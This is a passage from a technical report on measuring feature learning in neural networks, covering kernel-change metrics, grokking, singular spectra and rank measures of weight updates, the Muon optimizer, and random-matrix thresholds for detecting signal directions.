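Other measures of the representation also change early. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that the effective dimension of the activations consistently changed before generalization, and that intervening on the activations' geometry sped up grokking by up to 52 times. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025), the activations of each class began to cluster before test accuracy rose. The paper concludes that this clustering is not necessary for generalization, so a change that accompanies grokking need not cause it.

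Test accuracy rises late even though the features improve throughout. Chou and colleagues attribute the delay to the final layer, which adjusts to the training examples faster than the features improve. They computed the alignment between the last-layer kernel and the labels separately on training and test data. The training alignment was well above the test alignment before grokking. The gap peaked at about the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank toward zero as test accuracy rose. It was much smaller in comparison runs that did not grok. Label alignment is therefore more informative when measured on both sets.

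The same researchers re-examined Kumar and colleagues' MNIST example, in which enlarged initial weights and a training set of only 1,000 images delay generalization. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe, which is a new linear classifier on the frozen activations. Before test accuracy rose, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension increased, so the features were getting worse. A change in the kernel during this period would reflect worsening features rather than the formation of better ones. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, generalization was not delayed and the features did not get worse.

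### Rich dynamics without useful features

Nam and colleagues distinguish rich dynamics, in which training transforms the features in a way a linear model could not, from useful representations, which help the network predict well on new data. This distinction explains several of these cases. Rich training favors certain solutions, and whether those solutions generalize depends on the task.

Their metric for richness uses neither labels nor accuracy. It relies on the tendency of rich training to keep only as many feature directions as the outputs need. One runs n inputs through the network and records the p activations entering the last layer and the C outputs leaving it. The activations give the feature kernel T. The outputs give a second kernel, T_MP, which projects onto the functions that the outputs can express as linear combinations. The metric is

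D_LR = 1 − CKA(T, T_MP)

A value of 0 is the richest case, in which the features occupy only the directions that the outputs use, with equal strength in each. Values near 1 mean that the features and outputs share little structure. Once the activations are available, the computation takes on the order of npC operations.

In a simplified case where the features fill d directions equally and the outputs use k of them, D_LR equals 1 − √(k/d). The outputs of a ten-class classifier that fits its labels use nine directions after centering, so D_LR is 0 if the features fill only those nine, 0.5 if they fill 36, and 0.87 if they fill 512 (own calculation).

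To show that richness can hurt generalization, Nam and colleagues wrote the label of each MNIST image into its first ten pixels. These pixels held the correct label in the training set and a random label in the test set. When the researchers trained every layer of a four-layer network, it became rich, relied on the label pixels and generalized poorly. When they trained only the last layer, the features stayed at their random initial values, and the network used the whole image and generalized better. The rich network's outputs depended on just ten feature directions, which were of no use for recognizing the test digits.

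A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gives a starker comparison. Its D_LR was 0.031 with correct labels and 0.034 with fully shuffled labels, while its test accuracy fell from 95.0% to 9.5%, which is no better than guessing. The metric hardly distinguishes a network that has learned to recognize objects from one that has memorized random labels.

Kernel change has its own false alarms. Nam and colleagues trained an MNIST network with strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate, so that it learned almost nothing:

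| | Start | After 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Squared weight norm | 3,100 | 0.00002 |
| CKA with the initial feature kernel | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| D_LR | 0.59 | 1.0 |

The relative distance from initialization was above 99.9% (own calculation). Both this distance and the fall in CKA look like feature learning, and only D_LR moved in the lazy direction. In the theory of Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, decay only rescales the kernel. Biases may explain the difference. Shrinking every weight reduces a signal that passes through several layers much more than it reduces a bias added near the end, so the features change shape as well as size.

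In another test, Nam and colleagues divided the training targets by 0.2, 2 and 20, which should make training progressively lazier. D_LR rose from 0.05 to 0.11 and then 0.56, as they expected, while the CKA with the initial feature kernel stayed between 0.04 and 0.07. They take this as evidence against using kernel change to measure laziness. But a CKA this low means the features had changed greatly even in the supposedly laziest network. D_LR ranked the three networks by how far their features had narrowed, which doesn't show whether they had left the lazy regime.

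In a transformer that grokked arithmetic modulo 97, D_LR fell from 0.51 at step 200, before grokking, to 0.11 at step 3,000, after grokking. The features narrowed between these two checkpoints, but the two measurements don't show whether this happened before or after test accuracy rose.

The metric covers only the last layer and assumes balanced classes. It also suits language models poorly because their vocabulary is usually much larger than the width of the last layer. The outputs can therefore use every feature direction, so there is no smaller set of directions for the features to narrow to.

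### Different times for learning features and overfitting

Even without weight decay or random batches, weights can move a long way without the network learning useful features. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) analysed gradient flow in networks with m hidden neurons. The labels depend on a single hidden direction in the input, plus noise. Each neuron's input weights form a vector of length 1, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of weights.

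The outcome depends on the initial size of the output weights. Lazy initialization makes them about √m, while the alternative keeps their size fixed as the network gets wider. The next table lists the main stages, with times given up to constant factors.

| Initial output weights | Time | Movement of the weights | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 1 | Input weights turn toward the hidden direction | Training and test error fall together |
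| Fixed size | m | Output weights grow to about √m, and input weights lose the hidden direction | Training error falls to zero, test error rises |
| About √m | 1/m | Input weights move by about 1/√m | Both errors fall to the level of a linear fit |
| About √m | 1 | Input weights move by about their own length, perpendicular to the hidden direction | Training error falls, test error stays constant |

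Under lazy initialization, a network whose output weights are still too small to fit the noise enters a further stage at a time of about m, in which those weights grow until the training error reaches zero.

Under lazy initialization, input weights that move by about their own length are only fitting noise in the training labels, although movement this large would normally suggest feature learning. The movement comes from the gradient of the training loss, not from optimizer drift. A jump in distance can therefore come from memorization as well as from new features or drift. With purely random labels and output weights of fixed size, the input weights even go through a stage, at a time of about √m, when they move this far without noticeably lowering the training error.

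With output weights of fixed size, the network learns features first and overfits later, the reverse of grokking, in which the network memorizes first. The two stages move further apart as the network gets wider, since overfitting begins at a time of about m. In this set-up, the output weights grow late in training as the network loses features, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

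These results depend largely on a method from statistical physics that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian random functions. Simulations of real two-layer networks trained with SGD agreed well with the predictions. Montanari and Urbani also proved, for output weights of fixed size, that the gap between training and test error stays small at times well below m^(1/4). This confirms that overfitting is delayed, though the proven delay is shorter than the one the physics method predicts.

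### Which claim each measure can support

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | The weights have moved | Whether the kernel or the features changed |
| CKA between the current and initial NTK | The network's kernel has changed shape, so it has left the lazy regime | Whether learning or decay changed it, and whether test accuracy will rise |
| Label alignment on training and test inputs | The kernel suits the labels, and equally well on new data or not | Whether the network's outputs are already accurate |
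| D_LR | The last layer's features have narrowed to those the outputs use | Whether those features generalize, and what earlier layers do |
| Linear probe or critical dimension on test inputs | The features separate the classes on new data | Which weight change was responsible |

To interpret a sudden growth in distance, one should compare the kernels from just before and just after it with each other, as well as with the initial kernel. The direct comparison matters because CKA with the initial kernel may already be close to zero by then and could barely fall further. The accuracy of a linear probe on held-out data at the same two checkpoints shows whether the features improved. If the kernel changed but the probe's accuracy did not, the network may have memorized training examples or reshaped its features through weight decay, and the growth in distance is not evidence of useful new features.

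## Computing the rank and singular spectrum of the accumulated update

The singular values of a layer's accumulated update, W_t − W_0, show how many directions the layer changed along. A kernel comparison can show that the network's features changed, but not the number of directions. Results are hard to compare between papers, though, because researchers use "update spectrum" for several different matrices and count directions in several ways.

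### Three matrices with the same name

| Spectrum | What each row of the matrix holds | What a dominant first value means |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated update | The change in one output neuron's weights since the start | The layer's change acts mostly on one input direction and produces one output direction |
| Trajectory PCA | A whole flattened W_t − W_0, one row per checkpoint, with column means subtracted | The weights moved roughly along a straight line |
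| Step-window spectrum | A whole flattened weight change, one row for each of the last 10 or 20 | The recent changes were nearly parallel, in the same or opposite directions |

Only the accumulated update keeps the layer's inputs as columns and its outputs as rows. The other two flatten the weights into one long vector, so a single direction in them can correspond to a matrix of any rank.

Two cases show how far the three can disagree. In the first, weight decay alone shrinks a 1,024-by-1,024 Gaussian matrix. In the second, a 2-by-2 matrix starts at zero, its top-left entry grows by 1 at each of the first ten steps, and its top-right entry grows by 1 at each of the next ten. The table gives the square of the first singular value as a share of the sum of all squared singular values, over the whole run (own calculations).

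| Movement | Accumulated update | Trajectory PCA | Step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Two entries in turn | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Decay moves the weights in a straight line, but the line points along the random initial matrix, which has no dominant direction. In the second case, the path changes direction halfway, yet the final update has only one nonzero row and therefore has rank one.

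Trained networks show the same kind of disagreement. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and applied trajectory PCA to each attention matrix. In the runs that grokked, one component accounted for 68–83% of the variance, so the movement looked almost one-dimensional. The step-window spectrum of the same kind of run was much flatter. Before grokking, the ratio of the singular values on either side of its main gap averaged 1.40. The ratio averaged 2.83 in matched runs without weight decay, nearly all of which only memorized, so the more concentrated spectrum belonged to the networks that failed to generalize. Xu's explanation is that memorization gradients are closely aligned, while a network forming a general solution spreads its updates over more directions.

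The spectrum also depends on which weights are included. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* pools the attention matrices of all layers into one vector per checkpoint and finds that the step window collapses to one direction at generalization. This result describes the joint movement of all these matrices at that time, and any one layer's accumulated update may still have high rank. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) instead computes the step window for single layers. With a window of 20 changes, this takes very little computation because it only needs the eigenvalues of the 20-by-20 matrix of inner products between changes. Those eigenvalues are squared singular values, so an eigenvalue ratio of 4 corresponds to a singular value ratio of 2.

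Many papers also report the singular values of W_t without subtracting W_0, which can hide a large change. The 1,024-by-1,024 Gaussian layer has a stable rank of about 256. Adding the rank-one update from the earlier example, in directions unrelated to the initial weights, has a large effect on the layer's output but leaves the stable rank at about 256 (own calculation). The accumulated update alone has a stable rank of exactly 1.

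### Counting the directions in a spectrum

The next table applies five common measures of rank, one of them in two versions, to two accumulated updates (own calculations). The first is an 8-by-8 matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.000001 and 0. The second is a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with one singular value of 1 and 1,023 of 0.05, a crude picture of one strong direction plus weak noise.

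| Measure | Definition | 8-by-8 | 1,024-by-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | Number of nonzero singular values | 7 | 1,024 |
| Numerical rank | Number above a cutoff, here 10⁻⁶ times the largest | 6 | 1,024 |
| 90%-energy count | Fewest singular values whose squares reach 90% of the total | 2 | 882 |
| Stable rank | Sum of the squares divided by the largest square | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared | exp(−Σ p log p) with p = σ²/Σσ² | 2.1 | 264 |
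| Entropy effective rank, unsquared | exp(−Σ p log p) with p = σ/Σσ | 3.9 | 985 |

The entropy measures treat the spectrum as a set of shares p that add up to 1. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the exponential of the entropy is exactly k. Papers use different formulas, so a reported "effective rank" means little without its formula. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026), which is also the source of the 10⁻⁶ cutoff, squares the singular values before computing the shares. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) leaves them unsquared, following a 2007 definition by Roy and Vetterli. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) squares them but reports the entropy itself, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1.

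Exact rank is nearly useless on real checkpoints because rounding alone makes almost every singular value nonzero. Numerical rank has a similar problem when gradient noise is far above the cutoff. In the large example, the entropy measures and the 90%-energy count mostly reflect the weak directions because there are so many. Stable rank is the only measure in the table that reveals the strong direction.

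The weakness of stable rank is that it depends heavily on the largest singular value. If that value doubles from 10 to 20 in the 8-by-8 example and nothing else changes, the stable rank falls from 1.3 to 1.1, although no direction has disappeared. A falling stable rank can therefore mean either that the leading direction grew or that the others shrank. Plotting the top few singular values alongside it shows which happened. None of these measures establishes how large a singular value must be to stand out from noise.

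### How rank can grow one direction at a time

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) proved that the rank of the weights in a simplified transformer grows in separate stages. In each attention head, the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how strongly each token draws on the others, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what information passes between them. These matrices affect the network only through the products W_K W_Qᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ.

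The simplification is to make all four matrices diagonal. Each diagonal entry of a product is then u_i·v_i, one number from each matrix, and the rank is the number of these entries that are not zero. Call each entry a mode. Let g_i be the rate at which the loss falls as u_i·v_i increases. Under gradient flow,

du_i/dt = g_i·v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i·u_i

so the sum w_i = u_i + v_i obeys dw_i/dt = g_i·w_i. (If g_i is negative, u_i and v_i grow with opposite signs instead.) Starting from weights of a small size α, training goes through the following steps:

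1. While all the weights are tiny, the gradients g_i barely change, so each mode grows exponentially at its own fixed rate |g_i|.
2. The loss stays flat, because no mode is large enough to affect the output. This lasts until the fastest mode reaches a size of about 1, at a time of log(1/α)/max|g_i|.
3. That mode settles at its full size within a time that does not depend on α. The loss drops and the rank rises by one.
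4. The gradients take new values at this solution. The remaining modes keep growing exponentially, now at new rates, until the next one reaches full size.

Suppose three modes have rates of 2, 1 and 0.5. With α = 0.0001, log(1/α) is 9.2, so the first mode becomes active at time 9.2/2 = 4.6. The next table shows how small the other two still are at that time (own calculations).

| α | First mode active at | Second mode | Third mode |
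|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

With a very small α, only one mode is visible when the loss first drops. At α = 0.1, the three modes overlap, so the stages are hard to distinguish. The delay before the second mode appears depends on how fitting the first mode has changed the second mode's gradient. At α = 10⁻⁴, the second mode needs another 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1 if its growth rate is still 1, and 9.2 if fitting the first mode has halved that rate.

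Sudden growth in a leading singular value can therefore be the end of a long, steady process. When α is 10⁻⁴, the first mode has reached only 1% of its full size halfway to its activation time. On a linear scale it looks flat and then jumps, while on a logarithmic scale it rises in a straight line from the start. In a real network, gradient noise may hide the early part of that line.

The theorem assumes that only the attention weights train and that they are diagonal, and it holds in the limit where α goes to zero. It also assumes gradient flow, so there is no batch noise, momentum or weight decay. No two modes may become active at the same time, and each intermediate solution must be a strict local minimum among the active modes. This last condition excludes cross-entropy loss, under which weights can keep growing forever. Activation functions must be smooth, which rules out ReLU. In a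 toy experiment with one diagonal attention head, the stages were already partly visible at α = 0.01.

### Rank growth in vision transformers and GPT-2

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then dropped most of these assumptions. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They trained all layers, using full matrices, ordinary initial weights, cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, and repeated the CIFAR runs with SGD.

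For each attention head, they measured the stable rank of the change in W_K W_Qᵀ and in W_V W_Oᵀ since initialization. Using the products excludes one kind of movement that doesn't affect the head's behavior. If training rotates W_K and W_Q together within the head's internal space, both matrices change but their product stays the same. However, the rank of the change in a product can differ from the rank of either matrix's accumulated update. For example, if W_K and W_Q each change by a rank-one matrix, the change in their product can have rank two.

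The stable rank rose gradually in all of these settings but remained low compared with that of the initial product. In GPT-2 it stayed small for the whole run. The rank rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A low-rank update is consistent with earlier reports that trained transformer weights are not low-rank, since adding a low-rank change to a full-rank random matrix still gives a full-rank matrix.

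To test the effect of initialization, the researchers multiplied the starting weights of a CIFAR-10 transformer by different factors, except in the initial token layer. Smaller starting weights gave a lower final stable rank and a clearer sequence of growing components, as the theory predicts. Some of this pattern remained at the ordinary initialization scale.

These experiments show the low-rank change and its gradual growth well beyond the theorem's setting, but they are weaker evidence for the rank rising by exactly one at a time. The stable-rank curves average over the 8 or 12 heads in a layer, which would smooth out jumps. None of the runs used weight decay, so decay cannot explain the growth. Gradient noise might explain some of it, because noise that builds up in many directions also raises the stable rank.

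### How Muon changes the spectrum

The stagewise picture depends on the optimizer. A step of plain gradient descent has the same relative singular values as the gradient, so a dominant gradient direction also dominates the step. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, evens out the singular values of each step. As Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) explain in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, it keeps a running sum of gradients, writes this matrix as USVᵀ, and takes the step

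W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon approximates UVᵀ, whose nonzero singular values are all 1, with a few matrix multiplications. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, note that the usual version leaves singular values spread between about 0.5 and 1.5. *Musec* (2026) measured the steps while training a medium-sized GPT-style model and found that those for the attention and feedforward matrices had nearly full effective rank.

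A single Muon step therefore has almost no leading direction, and the accumulated update can develop one only if a direction persists from step to step. A direction that every step reinforces reaches a singular value of Nη after N steps. If the steps are otherwise random, the other singular values of their sum are at most about 2√N·η. The reinforced direction reaches 100η after 100 steps, compared with at most about 20η for the others, and 10,000η after 10,000 steps, compared with at most about 200η (own calculation, without momentum or weight decay). Under SGD, however, one unusual batch with a large gradient can create a leading direction in a single step.

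Muon can also reverse the order in which directions appear. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies two matrices P and Q trained so that PQᵀ matches a target. From a small initialization, gradient descent learns the target's largest singular values first. Under Muon, once the matrices have aligned with the target, every singular value of P and Q grows by the learning rate η per step, so those with the smallest target values reach them first and then stop growing.

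If the target has singular values 4, 1 and 0.25, and P and Q contribute equally to each, then the singular values of P must reach the square roots, 2, 1 and 0.5. With η = 0.01, Muon reaches these after 200, 100 and 50 steps. The next table shows the singular values of P during training (own calculations). They are almost the same as those of its accumulated update because P starts near zero.

| Directions completed | Gradient descent | Stable rank | Muon | Stable rank |
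|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.00 |
| Two | 2, 1, 0 | 1.25 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Three | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.31 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 1.31 |

Both optimizers learn the same solution, but the stable rank rises under gradient descent and falls under Muon, so neither a rising nor a falling rank is a general sign of learning.

Batch noise partly restores the original order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that when the gradient is small compared with the noise, the average Muon step becomes roughly proportional to the gradient again. In one dimension, Muon reduces a gradient to its sign, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 both produce a step of 1. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 before taking the sign changes the average steps to 0.08 and 0.16 (own calculation), so the stronger direction again grows faster.

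In their experiments with larger models, rank also rose with batch size, but by varying amounts. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank of the query-key product rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank of the weights by only 0.6%. Even so, a difference in rank between two Muon runs may come from batch size rather than from what the networks learned.

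Goyal and Ramkumar directly measured accumulated updates in a 12-layer GPT-style language model that they trained on 0.8 billion tokens. Each block's output matrices started at zero, so their current weights are the accumulated update. Under AdamW, the effective rank of the attention output matrices rose throughout the run and was still rising at the end. Muon, by contrast, can produce a full-rank matrix in its first step. Slow growth in rank can therefore be due to the optimizer, and a different optimizer can produce a very different curve on the same data.

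Most other comparisons use the full weights W_t, so they are less direct evidence about accumulated updates. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found flatter spectra under Muon than under Adam throughout training, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* found the same for query, key and value matrices. The difference does not appear in every model. In small-scale tests, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) found that AdamW lowered the stable rank of a language model but not that of a vision transformer, while Muon preserved it in both.

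Steps with flat singular spectra can also trace a low-dimensional path, because each step can spread over all of a layer's directions while successive steps remain nearly parallel. *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW in four-layer networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, and Muon slightly lowered the dimensionality of the weight trajectory in the deeper layers. This is another reason not to infer trajectory PCA from the spectrum of single steps.

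A higher rank also doesn't mean better features. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between several input and output formats, showing it only some of the pairings. Both SGD and a simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly. With SGD, the shared hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the true dimension of the task, and the network handled the unseen pairings. With simplified Muon, the layer's effective rank was much higher, and the network memorized the pairings it saw. Muon did better in Goyal and Ramkumar's language model, reaching a validation loss of 3.28 against 3.40 for the best AdamW setting. But they concluded that the flatter weight spectrum did not cause the lower loss, because one variant kept Muon's high rank without matching its loss, and AdamW performed well despite its much lower rank.

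## Deciding when a singular direction stands out from random noise

Every matrix has a largest singular value, even if its entries are pure noise. To tell whether a leading direction of the accumulated update means anything, we need to know how large the singular values of noise alone would be. Random matrix theory gives these sizes exactly for large matrices with independent entries. The entries of real updates are only approximately independent, which causes one of the false alarms described below.

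### The Marchenko-Pastur bulk

Suppose an n-by-m matrix contains independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, its singular values fill a band with sharp edges, from

s·|√n − √m| to s·(√n + √m)

This band is the Marchenko-Pastur bulk, and the law of the same name describes how densely the singular values fill it. For a square matrix, the density at σ is

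√(4s²n − σ²) / (πs²n)

It is highest at zero and falls to nothing at the upper edge, 2s√n.

If each entry of a 1,024-by-1,024 update contains noise with standard deviation 0.0001, the bulk ends at 0.0001 × (32 + 32) = 0.0064. This edge is approximate for a finite matrix, but at this size the largest noise singular value varies by only about 0.4% between random draws (own calculation).

The noise level s isn't known in advance, but one can estimate it from the median singular value, which a few outliers hardly affect. For an n×n noise matrix, the median is about 0.81·s√n, so the largest singular value due to noise should be about 2.5 times the median (own calculation).

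### The BBP threshold

Now add a signal θuvᵀ to the noise, where u and v have length 1 and θ is the signal's strength. The signal produces an outlier only if θ exceeds

θ_c = s·(nm)^(1/4)

For a square matrix this is s√n, half the bulk edge, so it is 0.0032 in the example. This is the BBP threshold, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who described the transition in 2005. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the bulk edge, and the leading singular vectors are no closer to u and v than random vectors would be. Above it, for a square matrix,

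largest singular value = θ + θ_c²/θ

squared overlap with the signal = 1 − θ_c²/θ²

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the measured direction and the true one. The next table applies these formulas to the example (own calculations).

| Signal strength | Signal energy as a share of noise energy | Largest singular value | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 0.02% | 0.0064 | 0 |
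| 0.0032 | 0.10% | 0.0064 | 0 |
| 0.0040 | 0.15% | 0.0066 | 0.36 |
| 0.0064 | 0.39% | 0.0080 | 0.75 |
| 0.0128 | 1.56% | 0.0136 | 0.94 |

A signal weaker than the bulk edge can still produce an outlier, because noise adds to it. Noise alone stretches a typical input direction by 0.0032 and reaches the bulk edge of 0.0064 only along a rare direction where its contributions line up. A signal somewhat above 0.0032, combined with the noise that happens to align with it, is enough to exceed 0.0064.

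The energy column gives squared Frobenius norms. The noise has 1,024 directions, so each holds about 0.1% of its energy on average, and a signal only has to exceed that average to be detectable. A cutoff such as "directions with at least 1% of the energy" would miss most of the detectable signals in the table. The relative distance from initialization would miss them too, because a signal with 0.1% of the noise energy increases the norm of the update by only 0.05%.

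The measured singular value also overstates the signal, by 25% when the true strength is 0.0064. For a square matrix, this can be corrected by solving the first formula for θ, which gives θ = (σ + √(σ² − 4θ_c²))/2 for a measured value σ. The direction is harder to correct because the leading singular vector still consists mostly of noise just above the threshold.

### What the first gradient step adds

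In a neural network, the signal comes from the gradient. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved that the first gradient step is nearly rank one. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, with input weights W and output weights a. It learns from n examples with random Gaussian inputs, and n, d and N all grow in proportion. Only W trains, for one step on all the examples. The argument goes as follows:

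1. The network's output starts near zero, so the error on each example is close to its label y.
2. The gradient for one neuron averages, over the examples, the product of the input, the error, the neuron's output weight and the slope of its activation function.
3. If the slope always equalled its average μ, the gradient would be proportional to μ·(Xᵀy/n)·aᵀ, where X holds the inputs. This has one input direction and one output direction.
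4. The slope actually varies between examples, but these variations mostly cancel. What they leave is smaller than the gradient, in spectral norm, by a factor of about log²n/√n.

The input direction Xᵀy/n is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so the step contains information about the task. Let A be the size of the target function's linear part and B its total size. The strength of the spike that the step adds to the weights is

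θ = μη·√(A² + B²·d/n)

where η is the learning rate. An outlier appears in the updated weights when θ exceeds (N/d)^(1/4), which is the BBP threshold for their initial matrix.

Only the A² term points toward the target. The other term comes from chance correlations between inputs and labels in that sample, and it shrinks as n grows. If the target has no linear part (for example, the square of one input, minus that square's average), A is zero. A large enough step still produces an outlier, but its direction is unrelated to the target. An outlier can therefore come from the training labels and still not help on new data.

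The threshold applies to the weights W_1, not to the accumulated update W_1 − W_0. After one step, the accumulated update is that step, which is nearly rank one at any learning rate. With a small learning rate, the spike can therefore be indistinguishable from noise in the spectrum of W_1 but clear in the spectrum of the update.

The size of the step does determine what the network can do with the new direction. Ba and colleagues compared two ways of setting the learning rate as the network grows:

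| | Small step, η constant | Large step, η ∝ √N |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spectral distance | About constant | Grows as √N |
| Relative Frobenius distance | Falls as 1/√N | About constant |
| New features | Better than the initial ones, but no better than the best linear model | Can beat the best linear model and many fixed kernels, for some targets |

Feature quality was measured by fitting new output weights on fresh examples. The small-step limit holds for odd activation functions and for any fixed number of steps, though the experiments suggest that it can fail in longer training. A network can thus have an outlier and still predict no better than a linear model.

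This is consistent with the spectral condition of Yang and colleagues, which relies on activations that line up with the update. Here the inputs are random, and a random vector with 1,024 entries typically has 1/32 of its length along any given direction. For such an input, a rank-one update with a singular value of 1 changes the output of a standard Gaussian layer by about 3% (own calculation).

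### When an aligned outlier improves predictions

In *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) calculated the test error after one large gradient step. They treated the updated weights as a random bulk plus one spike, then trained the output weights on new examples. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, but its results closely matched simulations of actual two-layer networks with 2,000 inputs.

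The cosine between the spike and the target is A/√(A² + B²·d/n), which follows from the earlier formula. For a target built from the tanh function, this gives 0.69 when the step uses as many examples as there are input dimensions and 0.95 when it uses ten times as many (own calculations). Better alignment gave a lower test error. The retrained network could represent nonlinear functions along the spike but only linear ones in every other direction. The step also widened the bulk, especially when it used few examples.

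Cui and colleagues measured the spike's strength by how much it changes each neuron's input relative to the input's original size. A 20% change was enough to clearly lower the test error. With 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons, a spike of this strength has a singular value of about 9, while the critical strength is 1 and the bulk ends at 2. A spike at the critical strength would change each neuron's input by only about 2% (own calculations). So in a large matrix, an outlier can be visible long before it has much effect on the features.

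Even an outlier that points toward the target may not help. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks with many layers but no activation functions, in the limit of infinite width. They proved that one gradient step adds a rank-one spike to the feature kernel of every layer. The spike comes from the correlation between inputs and labels, and its strength in layer ℓ is proportional to

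η²·ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6

The factor that depends on ℓ is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth, so the same learning rate changes deeper layers far more.

They tested whether this helped by fitting the labels with ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), once on the features from before the step and once on those from after it. The new predictions were the old ones multiplied by a constant of at least 1. The ridge penalty shrinks predictions, and the step partly reverses this, which reduces systematic error but amplifies noise.

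Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the data. In the model, the inputs vary equally in all directions except one, which has extra variance γ. The target's alignment with that direction is ρ, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². If γ or ρ is zero, no learning rate beats a well-tuned ridge regression on the original features, although the kernel still acquires its spike.

The step is guaranteed to help when ρ²/σ² lies between two bounds. With half as many examples as inputs, the lower bound is 40 for γ = 0.1, 4.5 for γ = 1 and 1.3 for γ = 10 (own calculations from the paper's formula). Stronger structure in the inputs therefore makes the spike useful at higher noise levels. The step may also help outside these bounds. The result covers a single step in linear networks, whose features cannot become nonlinear.

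### A transition in the weights that the update does not show

After many steps, an outlier can exist in the spectrum of the weights or of the accumulated update but not in both. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model simple enough to work through completely.

A single linear layer W learns to reproduce a rank-one "teacher" matrix W* = uvᵀ, where u and v have length 1. The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1 and the data are unlimited. With squared error, the average gradient is W − W*, so a step with learning rate ε gives

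W ← (1 − ε)W + εW*

Each step multiplies the difference between W and W* by 1 − ε. After t steps,

W_t = xW_0 + (1 − x)W*, where x = (1 − ε)^t

The initial weights fade while the signal grows. If W_0 is an N-by-D matrix with entries of variance σ_W²/D, the signal has strength 1 − x and the BBP threshold is xσ_W(N/D)^(1/4). For a square matrix with σ_W = 1, the threshold is x, so the outlier appears when 1 − x > x, or x < 1/2. With ε = 0.1, x falls to 1/2 after 6.6 steps, so the outlier first appears at step 7. The next table shows this case (own calculations).

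| Step | x | Signal strength | Bulk edge | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The largest singular value is falling when the outlier appears. It reaches its minimum of about 0.83 near step 12, then rises toward 1. Someone watching for a jump in the largest singular value would miss the transition, because the outlier emerges as the bulk shrinks faster than the largest singular value does.

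The signal grows smoothly from the first step. The transition at step 7 is the point where the leading singular direction of W_t starts to point toward the teacher, and the learning process does not change there.

The accumulated update behaves quite differently (the derivation that follows is this report's own). Subtracting W_0 from the formula for W_t gives

W_t − W_0 = (1 − x)(W* − W_0)

The matrix W* − W_0 does not change during training, so every singular value of the update is scaled by the same factor 1 − x and the singular vectors stay fixed. The stable rank, the entropy measures and the ratio between any two singular values are therefore constant, and no measure of the spectrum's shape can reveal the transition in W_t.

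Whether the update has an outlier depends only on whether the teacher's strength exceeds the threshold set by the initial weights. The teacher W* has strength 1, and the threshold for W_0 is σ_W(N/D)^(1/4). The next table shows three cases for a square matrix with ε = 0.1 (own calculations).

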